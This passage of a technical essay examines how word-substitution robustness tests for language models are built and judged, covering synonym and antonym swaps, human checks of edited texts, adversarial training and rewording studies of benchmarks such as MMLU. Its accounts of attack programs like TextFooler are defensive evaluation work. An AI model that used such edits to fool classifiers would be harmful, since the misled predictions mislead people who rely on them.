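People did worse than all four programs, possibly because they were watching the classifier's confidence. They knew they were supposed to preserve the meaning, but the easiest way to make a good classifier call a review positive is to make the review more positive. At least one of the programs, TextFooler, has filters that stop it from using the most obvious opposites. Mozes and colleagues did not test this explanation.

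In every row that allows a comparison, the edits that changed the prediction preserved the sentiment less often than other edits did, so a random sample of all edits would have overstated how often they preserved it. Many of the classifier's apparent mistakes on people's edits were correct predictions, because the edits had changed the review's sentiment.

All these percentages are probably somewhat high, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale. This may help explain why BAE kept the label in 82% of cases in their study but only 55.4% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several people's ratings, which removes some individual mistakes, and they used full film reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, which give a reader less context for judging the label after a bad swap.

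*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in people's edits of personal statements. Its 349 raters judged whether each statement followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original, without comparing it with the original itself. Edits by language models did about as well as the originals, but edits by people did worse, and the study excluded 70 of the 293 human edits. Someone other than the editor therefore still has to check edits made by hand.

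### What the rejected 90% in Adversarial GLUE means

Adversarial GLUE is a collection of edited texts for testing language models. Wang and colleagues began with the output of many attack programs and rejected most of it. They say in their summary that around 90% of the adversarial examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but annotators never read most of the rejected texts. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) repeats this claim.

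Wang and colleagues first dropped edits that changed one model's prediction but not the predictions of two others. They then dropped word-level edits that altered more than 15% of the words. Five annotators labelled each remaining text, and it stayed in the collection only if at least four chose the original label. The table gives averages for five word-level programs, one of which mainly introduces misspellings.

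| Dataset | Rejected before anyone read them | Rejected by annotators | Kept | Share of read texts that annotators rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE (entailment) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

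The figures to compare with other human checks are in the last column, and they are still high. Of the texts that annotators read, 32% to 52% failed because too few annotators agreed on a label, and another 18% to 31% failed because the annotators agreed on a label other than the original.

Some unedited texts would fail this rule too. Individual workers chose the dataset's label for 89.2% of unedited film-review sentences and 80.4% of unedited MNLI examples. If their mistakes were independent, requiring at least four out of five workers to choose that label would reject about 9% of the unedited film-review sentences and 25% of the unedited MNLI examples. The sample also overrepresents bad edits, because an edit that changes three models' predictions is more likely to have changed the right answer as well.

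Wang and colleagues also measured how much their annotators agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. On film-review sentences, it was 0.738 for unedited texts but only 0.20 for those edited by TextFooler, which means that many of the edits had left the sentiment unclear. It rose to 0.49 for the edited texts they kept, as expected, because they had removed the texts that people disagreed about.

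A strict rule like this makes sense for building a collection of test items, where rejecting a good edit only wastes some work, but it is a poor way to estimate how many edits were bad. The same is true of using language models as judges. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two such judges assessed 529 edits meant to change an opinion about food or service. According to most human readers, 17% of the edits failed. The judges rejected 84% of these failures, but they also rejected half of the successful edits. A tester who read only the edits that both judges accepted would find few bad ones and could badly underestimate how many there were in the full set.

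### A protocol for checking edited texts

These studies suggest a procedure that a tester can follow with a few hundred texts and a group of paid readers.

1. **Sample the changed predictions.** Draw the main sample at random from the edits that changed the model's answer, before any extra filtering. Add a smaller sample of edits that did not change it, to see whether bad edits are concentrated among the reported errors.
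2. **Train the readers on unedited texts.** Wang and colleagues required workers to answer at least 85% of 20 practice examples correctly. Of 100 workers for each task, 70 qualified for film reviews but only 33 for MNLI. For texts in other languages, the readers should be native speakers.
3. **Collect labels without showing the original.** Mix the edited texts with unedited ones, including their own originals, and make sure that no reader sees both versions of a text. Let readers answer "unclear", so that they do not have to guess.
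4. **Ask about meaning separately.** Afterwards, show the original and edited versions together with the changed words highlighted, and ask whether the change preserves the meaning. Include a few pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "good" and "bad", to catch readers who have misunderstood.
5. **Report the disagreement.** Give the number of readers per text, their agreement on edited and unedited texts, and the number of texts without a clear majority. Publish the exact questions too.

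The tester can then compare the labels for each pair of texts. Suppose that a sentiment test produces 200 changed predictions on texts that the model had originally labelled correctly according to the dataset. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| What most readers chose | Texts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's label for both versions | 142 | Real error |
| The dataset's label for the original, the opposite for the edited text | 34 | False alarm |
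| The dataset's label for the original, no clear label for the edited text | 12 | Undecided |
| Something other than the dataset's label for the original | 12 | Unsuitable original |

Without the 12 unsuitable originals, 188 reports remain, of which 142 (76%) are real errors and 18% are false alarms. The other 6% should stay in the report as undecided. In a task with three or more labels, the tester also has to check the model's new answer whenever the edit has changed the correct label, because that answer may be wrong for both versions of the text.

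## Antonym swaps, where the prediction should usually change

A model can do well on a synonym test because it is not sensitive enough to the words. If its answer never depends on whether a review says "great" or "terrible", then changing "great" to "superb" won't affect it either. An antonym test checks for this fault by replacing a word with its opposite, such as "great" with "terrible" in "The acting is great", and counting an error if the prediction stays the same. Like the directional tests in CheckList, an antonym test relies on an assumption about how the edit affects the correct answer.

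The names for the two kinds of error come from Niu and Bansal's *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018). Oversensitivity means changing the prediction when the correct answer has not changed, and overstability means keeping the prediction when it has. Niu and Bansal tested programs that answer technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system, using edits such as changing "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". They scored each reply by how well its technical verbs and nouns matched those in a person's reply to the original message. That score should fall after an antonym swap, because the old reply no longer fits. For one model, the verb score went from 5.94 to 5.85 out of 100 and the noun score from 3.52 to 3.56, and neither change was significant. They concluded that the model was ignoring the edits.

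This evidence is weaker than it looks. With scores that low, the replies had little in common with the human ones even before the swaps, so the scores had little room to fall. Also, replies before and after the antonym swaps averaged 0.66 on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, so the edits did affect the replies, though perhaps not sensibly.

A second experiment gives a clearer case. Two copies of a program each held a private list and had to find the one entry they shared by exchanging messages. They succeeded 94% of the time in normal conversation. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word in the messages with a random one, except for the names of things on the lists, the programs succeeded 95% of the time. The programs were evidently using only the names.

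### When an antonym changes the label

An antonym is most likely to change the label when the word it replaces expresses the judgement being classified. For example, replacing "gripping" with "dull" in "The plot is gripping" turns praise into a complaint. In a longer review, the other sentences may outweigh the swap, as they did when TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest".

Sometimes the swapped word doesn't affect the correct answer. In an example from *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" entails the hypothesis "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odd, but its second half still supports the hypothesis.

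A negation can also cancel the antonym swap. If a program turns "The acting is good" into "The acting is not bad", the sentence is still praise, though fainter.

Many opposites are gradable, meaning that they are two ends of a scale and something can fall between them. Soup that is not hot, for example, is not necessarily cold. The premise "The soup is lukewarm" therefore contradicts both "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold", so swapping "hot" for "cold" in the hypothesis doesn't change the correct label. "Open" and "shut" have no middle ground, so a premise that contradicts "The door is open" will normally entail "The door is shut".

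Even when the correct label changes, the model's new answer can be wrong if the task has more than two labels. A test that only checks whether the answer changed will miss these errors.

A false alarm in an antonym test occurs when the tester counts an unchanged prediction as an error although the correct answer has not changed, the reverse of a false alarm in a synonym test. False alarms can make up a large share of the reported errors even if most swaps change the correct answer. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 swaps change it, and that the model is right 95% of the time on both these and the other 100. The model wrongly keeps its old answer on up to 45 of the 900 and rightly keeps it on 95 of the other 100. The tester therefore reports at most 140 errors, of which 95, or at least about 68%, are false alarms. A search that tries several antonyms per text and stops when the prediction stays the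 same will make the problem worse.

### Training against synonym swaps

When a model does poorly on a synonym test, developers often train it on edited texts with their original labels. Chen, Ji and Evans tested whether this makes models overstable, using the entailment dataset MNLI and the duplicate-question dataset QQP.

The antonym test replaced one word per pair with its opposite from WordNet, trying the most influential words first. It left out neutral pairs and pairs of questions that were not duplicates, because an antonym rarely changes those labels. For example, changing "lose" to "gain" in a question about how to lose weight will not make it a duplicate of one about how to learn French. In one successful attack, "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" became "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" BERT still classified it as a duplicate of a question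 about the main difference between the two, with 97.6% confidence.

The table gives attack success rates for BERT after four kinds of training. An antonym attack succeeds when the prediction stays the same. Lower rates are better in every column.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
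| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced Adversarial Training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER randomly replaces words with listed synonyms throughout training, so that the model learns to give the same answer to all versions. It greatly reduced oversensitivity but made BERT more overstable on both datasets. With RoBERTa on MNLI, the antonym success rate rose further, from 55.9% to 67.2%.

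The trade-off does not seem to be inevitable, though. A2T, which trains on edits found by a search, also made BERT less sensitive to synonyms, and its antonym results were no worse on MNLI and better on QQP. (With RoBERTa they were one or two points worse.)

The synonym lists may explain part of SAFER's result. Chen, Ji and Evans drew them from GloVe embeddings, accepting neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Since GloVe often places opposites close together, some of the listed synonyms were probably antonyms. Training on such a list directly teaches a model to ignore reversals of meaning. A list with fewer antonyms might do less damage, but they did not compare lists.

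Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, makes a synonym version and an antonym version of each training text. It then adjusts the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each text, so that the original ends up closer to the synonym version than to the antonym version. The more successful of its two forms adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, d(original, synonym version) + m − d(original, antonym version))

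Here d is the distance between two representations and m is a margin, which they set to 1. If the synonym version is 0.2 from the original and the antonym version is 0.3 from it, the penalty is 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9. Changing these distances to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the penalty to 0.3.

This cut BERT's antonym success rate on MNLI from 57.5% to 34.3%, and accuracy on unedited examples stayed at about 84%. It protected the model against synonym swaps less well than SAFER, but better than ordinary training.

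It is less clear that the model learned when an antonym should change its answer. The training and the test both used WordNet antonyms, and the penalty pushes every antonym version away from its original, including versions like the one about bad weather. A model could therefore improve its score by changing its answer whenever a familiar antonym appeared. Testing neutral pairs would have been a good check, because their label usually stays the same after an antonym swap, but the antonym test left them out. The study also doesn't report how many swaps changed the label according to human readers, only that antonyms change the meaning "most of the time".

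### The same trade-off in images

The idea that protecting a model against one error can cause the other comes from image recognition. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited pictures of handwritten digits until people read them as different digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but models trained to ignore small changes still classified the image as a 3.

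They trace the problem to how developers measure small changes. A perfect measure would put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Counting changed words fails this standard, because "The film was bad" is one word away from "The film was good", while "The movie was great" is two words away. A model trained to keep its answer through any two-word change must therefore get "The film was bad" wrong. A model trained without this requirement may still fail on "The movie was great".

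Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a perfect measure of similarity is as hard as solving the task, because a program with such a measure could label any new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. This is one reason not to expect any similarity threshold to separate good word swaps from bad ones in every sentence.

They also tested a model with a robustness certificate, which guaranteed that it would keep the correct original label on 87% of test images if each pixel's brightness changed by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits. The model's labels matched those of human readers on only 12% of the edited digits. The certificate covered edits that change the correct answer, as does a word list that allows "terrible" in place of "great".

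Models without such protection did better on these edits. On automatically edited digits that people had relabelled, with the same limit of 0.4, an unprotected model agreed with people 51% of the time, while the five protected models agreed 8% to 27% of the time. These gaps are much larger than those for text, where SAFER raised BERT's antonym success rate by five or six points.

### Edits written by people

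If a program cannot reliably change the label, people can write the edits and supply the new labels. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers did this for ten datasets, often ones they had built. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test item, usually with a different correct answer from the original. For example, the claim "Should uniforms be worn at school" becomes "Should uniforms be banned at school", so an argument against uniforms now supports the claim.

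The writers did not look at a model's predictions while editing, so the edits were not selected for causing errors. Gardner and colleagues say that adversarial examples are almost the opposite of contrast sets, because an adversarial example is meant to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. They also doubt that rules can reliably produce label-changing edits, because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already.

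A model counts as consistent on a set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. A model that never changes its answer will fail, as will one that changes to a wrong answer. The table shows the four datasets on which people also took the test. The models are from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are of historical interest.

| Dataset | Model, original → edited | Model, consistent sets | People, original → edited |
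|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 → 84.2 | 77.8% | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against claims) | 90.3 → 85.7 | 78.8% | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5 → 55.4 | 29.9% | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 → 32.5 | 17.6% | 76.0 → 73.0 |

The human scores help separate the model's errors from faults in the edits. On film reviews, people did almost equally well on the original and edited versions, so the model's 9.6-point drop is unlikely to come from bad editing. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, so some of the model's 15-point drop may come from edited questions being harder or less clear. The people tested were members of the research team who had not written the edits they saw, so ordinary readers might do worse.

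Crowd workers can write such edits too. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. For entailment, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit a new label, and three other workers checked each result. The team read every revised review and rejected about 2%, and they discarded about 9% of the entailment data.

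The workers often made changes other than antonym swaps. One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put scare quotes around "deep" and "realistic" and added "who are they kidding?" They also had to change ratings, for instance from 3 stars to 8. An automatic antonym swap would miss these changes, and could easily leave a review that praises the film in one sentence and gives it 3 stars in the next. Workers also differed in how they reversed a review. When two of them edited the same one, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%.

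These edits exposed a serious weakness in BERT on entailment. After training on about 1,700 ordinary pairs, it got 72.2% of ordinary test pairs right but only 39.7% of pairs with a revised premise. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs raised the scores to 90.4% and 54.3%, so more data of the same kind did not close the gap.

Adding revised pairs to the training data helped more. A model trained on 8,300 pairs scored 64.6% on revised premises when the training data mixed original and revised pairs, and 44.6% when it contained only original ones. The model trained on the mixture scored about four points lower on ordinary pairs (73.5% against 77.8%). Unlike Balanced Adversarial Training, this method uses a checked label for each edit, so it does not have to assume that every edit changes the answer.

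The main drawback is the labour. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes for most edits, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits, but about 15 minutes for each sentence that required a grammatical analysis. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers a total of about $10,800.

### Antonyms treated as noise

Some testers put antonym swaps in the same category as typing errors. *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) studies whether language models can cope with the kinds of noise found in real writing, including misspellings, missing words, scanning errors, and a "synonym and antonym swap" that uses WordNet and a database of paraphrases. The paper describes the edited texts as semantic-preserving variations, but an antonym swap does not preserve meaning.

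They measured robustness by comparing the embeddings of clean and edited texts. For an OpenAI embedding model, the cosine similarity averaged 0.98 with one kind of noise added to film reviews and 0.94 with five. They took this to mean that the model understood the text despite the noise, which is reasonable for misspellings but not for antonyms. If "I loved this film" and "I hated this film" have nearly the same embedding, the model has missed the difference, as sentence encoders often do. The averages combine all the kinds of noise, so they can't show how much of the apparent robustness is overstability.

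The study also asked models to correct errors in English, but it scored them on sentences by real writers, mostly learners, rather than on the artificial swaps. This was sensible, because an antonym swap often leaves nothing to correct. If a program changes "The soup was hot" to "The soup was cold", the new sentence is grammatical, and nothing in it suggests that the writer meant something else. Singh and colleagues instructed the model to be conservative and told it that a grammatical, natural sentence needs no correction, so it should return the new sentence unchanged. A tester who scored the output against the original sentence would mark this as a failure and reward a model that guessed "hot".

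Context can make an antonym swap look like a mistake. In "The soup was so cold that it burned my tongue", a careful editor would suspect that "cold" should be "hot", but would probably query the word rather than silently change it. A fair test would need to label these cases separately and accept a query as an answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can change the meaning, and list this as something to improve.

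### Opposites and negation in recent models

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, had a language model edit 50 programming problems one word at a time, for example changing "max" to "min", for up to ten rounds. They gave the edited problems to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problems. A program that still passed had presumably solved the original problem instead of the edited one. By this measure, the models adapted to the edit in only 54% of cases.

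However, they did not write new tests for the edited problems. Some edits may have left the old solution correct, in which case passing the old tests was not a mistake. A program that failed the old tests also counted as adapted even if it was just broken, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. These flaws bias the reported rate in opposite directions, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

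The edited problems could also contradict themselves, because the function names stayed the same. If a function is called "maxProfit" but the text describes finding the minimum, the model can follow only one of them. When Ismailov and Asanova gave the functions a neutral name, the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%.

Negation allows a cleaner test because it can rule out the original answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. The researchers looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly in the ordinary form, so repeating the answer is an error if the model is meant to take the negated question literally. Such questions are unusual, and a person might at first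 suspect a typo, but the researchers checked that they were grammatical and unambiguous.

Across eight models, the share of repeated answers ranged from 37% to 71%. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%, while the much older Gemma 3-27B had the lowest rate, 37.4%. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

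The models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of the open models. Negation weakened the parts that retrieve the original answer and strengthened parts that promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris". If the original answer had strong enough support, the models still gave it. The models also tended to default to certain alternatives, and they were especially likely to fail when the default was the answer they had to avoid. A model that tends to default to "Paris" would therefore have more trouble with "What is not the capital of France?" than with the question about Spain.

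*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the separate word "not". Many antonyms, such as "uninstall", add a negative prefix to a word, while others, such as "cold" for "hot", are different words. A tester who uses both kinds should report them separately, because a model may handle one much better than the other.

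## Testing current language models and reading the counts

Most of the synonym tests described so far used small classifiers. Developers now compare general-purpose language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with stored answers. Recent studies therefore edit the benchmark questions, keep the stored answers and measure how far the scores fall.

### Synonyms in exam questions

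Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three benchmarks. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B, which newer models have since overtaken. MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. From SQuAD, the study used 1,000 questions whose answers the model has to find in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has 135 open-ended questions about clinical cases, and a language model scores the answers against medical guidelines.

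Llama 3.3-70B rewrote each item once, replacing words with synonyms, under instructions to preserve the meaning and any technical terms. There was no search for edits that would make a model fail. Llama also wrote a second version of each item that changed the grammar but kept the words, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones.

| Benchmark | Score | Average fall, synonyms | Average fall, changed grammar |
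|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, % | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | Word overlap with the correct answer, % | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract command of language. This conclusion follows only if the edited questions still have the same answers.

The one MMLU example that they print gives some reason for doubt. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. Llama edited all four options:

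| Original option | Edited option |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities |

These are technical terms, which Llama had instructions to leave alone. "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and psychologists do not call it the "ladder of necessities". A student who knows the theory could still work out the answer, so the labelled answer is still correct. But the question now also tests whether the student can recognise a term from a loose paraphrase. Similar edits could do more damage in other subjects, such as law, where replacing "manslaughter" with "homicide" would produce an option that also covers murder.

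Kostić and colleagues do not report any check of the edited questions by people or by a second program. But they had Llama list its changes and published the edited questions, so others can check them.

The edited options also make it hard to compare the effects of synonym and grammar changes on MMLU. In the printed example, the grammar change leaves all four options as they were. On SQuAD, where Llama had to leave the correct answer in the passage unchanged, the two kinds of edit had much more similar effects.

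### Could spoiled questions explain the fall?

Kostić and colleagues did not make the following calculation, which uses only the scores in their table. Suppose that the edits left a share *q* of the MMLU questions without a correct answer, that models guessed among the four options on those questions, and that the edits had no effect on the rest. A model with an original accuracy of *a* percent would go from *a* to 25 on the spoiled questions, so:

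fall = q × (a − 25)

GPT-OSS-120b, for example, had an accuracy of 86.1% and lost 9.7 points. The implied share of spoiled questions is 9.7 / 61.1, or 15.9%. Other models give similar results:

| Model | Original accuracy | Fall in points | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 8.8 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18.4% |
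| GPT-4.1-Nano | 69.9% | 7.8 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 69.6% | 10.2 | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 17.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 19.6% |

Across the 21 models that scored clearly above chance, *q* ranges from about 15% to 24%, with a median of about 18%. The other two models started with scores too low to fall much. One started at 25.7% and fell by 0.9 points, and the other started at 13.3% and rose by 0.3 points.

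Spoiled questions would also explain why larger models lost more points on MMLU. Kostić and colleagues present the correlation of 0.84 between model size and the fall as evidence that larger models can be more fragile, but a more accurate model also has more correct answers to lose. If 17% of the questions were spoiled, a model with 85% accuracy would lose 10.2 points and one with 45% accuracy only 3.4, even if both handled every sound question consistently.

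The same assumption implies that the models' ranking should not change. The new score would be (1 − q) × a + 25q, which is always higher for a model that started higher. The ranking did stay almost the same. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so only two or three pairs changed order.

However, spoiled questions alone cannot explain these results, because every model would then have roughly the same *q*. The eight models with an accuracy of at least 80% have values of 15% to 17%, while the weaker ones have values of 16% to 24%. GPT-5-Nano and GPT-4.1-Nano started within 0.3 points of each other, yet one lost 10.2 points and the other 7.8. With nearly 16,000 questions, that difference is too large to be chance. The weaker models may be more sensitive to wording, or the stronger ones may be better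 at working out what a damaged question meant. The lowest *q* is also a rough upper limit on the share of questions that became pure guesswork. If that share were more than about 15%, Gemini 2.5 Flash should have lost more accuracy than it did, unless the edits made other questions easier.

A more basic problem is that the formula does not depend on why a model guesses. Suppose "Ladder of necessities" is a fair description of Maslow's theory, but a model does not recognise it and picks an option at random. The score falls by as much as if the question had no correct answer. The share *q* could therefore consist of spoiled questions, sound questions that the models got wrong, or a mixture. The assumption that models guess on spoiled questions may also be wrong. If an edit makes a different option correct, a good model will choose that option and score 0% on these questions instead of 25%.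 Spoiling about 10% of the questions in this way would be enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall.

To settle the matter, people who know the subjects would have to answer a random sample of the edited questions without seeing the originals or the stored answers, while others answered the originals. If about 15% of the edited questions no longer had the stored answer, spoiled questions would account for most of the fall. A sample of 300 would measure that share to within about four percentage points. A cheaper experiment would keep the edited questions but restore the original options. If the fall mostly disappeared, the edited options must have caused most of it, but the experiment wouldn't show whether they were wrong or merely unfamiliar.

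The results on SQuAD look more like real sensitivity to wording. If spoiled questions were the main cause, better models should again lose more, but larger models tended to lose less (a correlation of −0.47). SQuAD is also the benchmark on which Llama had to preserve the correct answer. Larger models also tended to lose less on AMEGA (−0.67).

The rankings changed more on SQuAD (Kendall's tau of 0.93) and AMEGA (0.89), and Kostić and colleagues call the leaderboards on these two benchmarks unstable. But some of the changes reflect small differences in score. In their example, GPT-4.1-Nano drops from 8th to 12th on SQuAD. These ranks match the benchmark's score for similarity of meaning, on which GPT-4.1-Nano and the four models that overtook it were within half a point of one another both before and after the edits.

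### Smaller falls in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues found much smaller effects from changing vocabulary. Their Brittlebench study tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, with edits ranging from typos to full paraphrases. In the most relevant condition, GPT-4o reworded each question with different vocabulary but kept its structure. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models saw no worked examples. A negative number means accuracy rose.

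| Model | Different vocabulary | Typos | Spaces around punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 4.28 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 4.83 | 9.32 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 7.54 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 8.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.56 | 9.27 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.83 | 7.49 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | −1.92 | 7.08 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −2.73 | 9.32 | 1.10 |

Llama 3.3-70B lost 0.83 points here, compared with 9.3 on MMLU in the study by Kostić and colleagues. The quality of the edits may explain part of the difference. Three AI experts rated GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. But the studies also used different benchmarks and different models to write the edits, so the comparison does not show that bad edits caused the larger fall. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may also have made the questions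 easier by putting them into more standard language.

GPT-5 is the exception, falling 4.83 points. It also lost 3.68 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, and about 4 when the prompt included a persona or an emotional phrase. Much of its fall therefore probably has little to do with synonyms. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less reliable than in normal use.

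The study's headline results need similar care. When the models saw no worked examples, putting quotation marks around Llama 3.1-8B's prompts caused the largest average fall, 21.6 points. With worked examples, Qwen3-8B fell 27.3 points after the same edit. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but this counts any change, even two nearly equal models swapping places. After free paraphrasing, the average rank correlation was 0.89, about the same as if two pairs of neighbouring models had swapped places. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the ranking more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

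Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from the difficulty of the questions. For example, suppose a model sees two questions in four versions each. It answers the first correctly every time and the second correctly in two versions. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the eight results have an average of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, which average 0.125. Wording then accounts for 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67%, of the variation.

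By this measure, wording accounted for about half of the variation in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But the share also depends on which questions are in the test. If the example had a third question that the model always got wrong, the share would fall from 67% to 33%, even though the model would be just as sensitive to the wording of the first two. Romanou and colleagues note a related effect on MMLU, where many models now do similarly well, so wording explains more of the remaining variation. They ran each version only once, so their figures include any variation that would have occurred without an edit.

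### Changes in both directions

A fall in accuracy is a net figure. Some edits turn a correct answer into a wrong one, while others turn a wrong answer into a correct one, and the two partly cancel out. To see both, a tester has to compare the answers question by question. With invented numbers, a test of 1,000 questions might give:

| | Edited text: right | Edited text: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original text: right** | 740 | 60 |
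| **Original text: wrong** | 30 | 170 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, a net loss of 30 correct answers, but the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 90 questions. It may also switch from one wrong option to another on some of the 170 questions it gets wrong both times, and neither figure includes those switches.

McNemar's test checks whether the net change is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the 910 questions with the same result both times. If the edits had no tendency to help or harm, each of the other 90 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. With *b* changes from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the test statistic is:

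χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

In this example, the statistic is (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10. If both directions were equally likely, a result this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which uses the same formula to compare instructions for writing code, also gives the ratio *b*/*c*. Here the ratio is 2, so the edits broke two correct answers for every wrong one they repaired.

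When there are few changes, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with nine changes, eight in one direction and one in the other. Nine fair coin tosses can come out in 2⁹ = 512 ways, of which 20 are at least that uneven, so the probability is 20/512, or about 0.04.

Using the same questions for both wordings also makes the estimate more precise. In the invented test, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point fall runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. If the tester had used a different set of 1,000 questions for each wording, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 6.6 points, which includes zero.

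McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two directions of change. If 45 answers had gone from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero even though 90 answers had changed. Tran describes a real case like this in the early results of a robustness study. One kind of edit replaced a word with another that people often confuse with it, such as "their" with "there". It changed about fifty answers on each model but hardly changed any model's overall accuracy. These word pairs are not synonyms, so the figure doesn't measure how often synonym swaps change answers, but changes can cancel out in the same way in a synonym test.

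Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test and found that the fall on MMLU was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models. This rules out chance, but spoiled questions would also produce significant falls. They report only the net fall for each model, so the number of answers that changed may be much larger. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, is more informative because it reports separately how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

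### Answers that change without an edit

Some of the 90 changes in the invented test might have happened even if the tester had run the original text twice. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable next word, so the same text should produce the same answer every time. But small rounding differences in the computation, which can depend on what else a server is processing, sometimes change which word is most probable.

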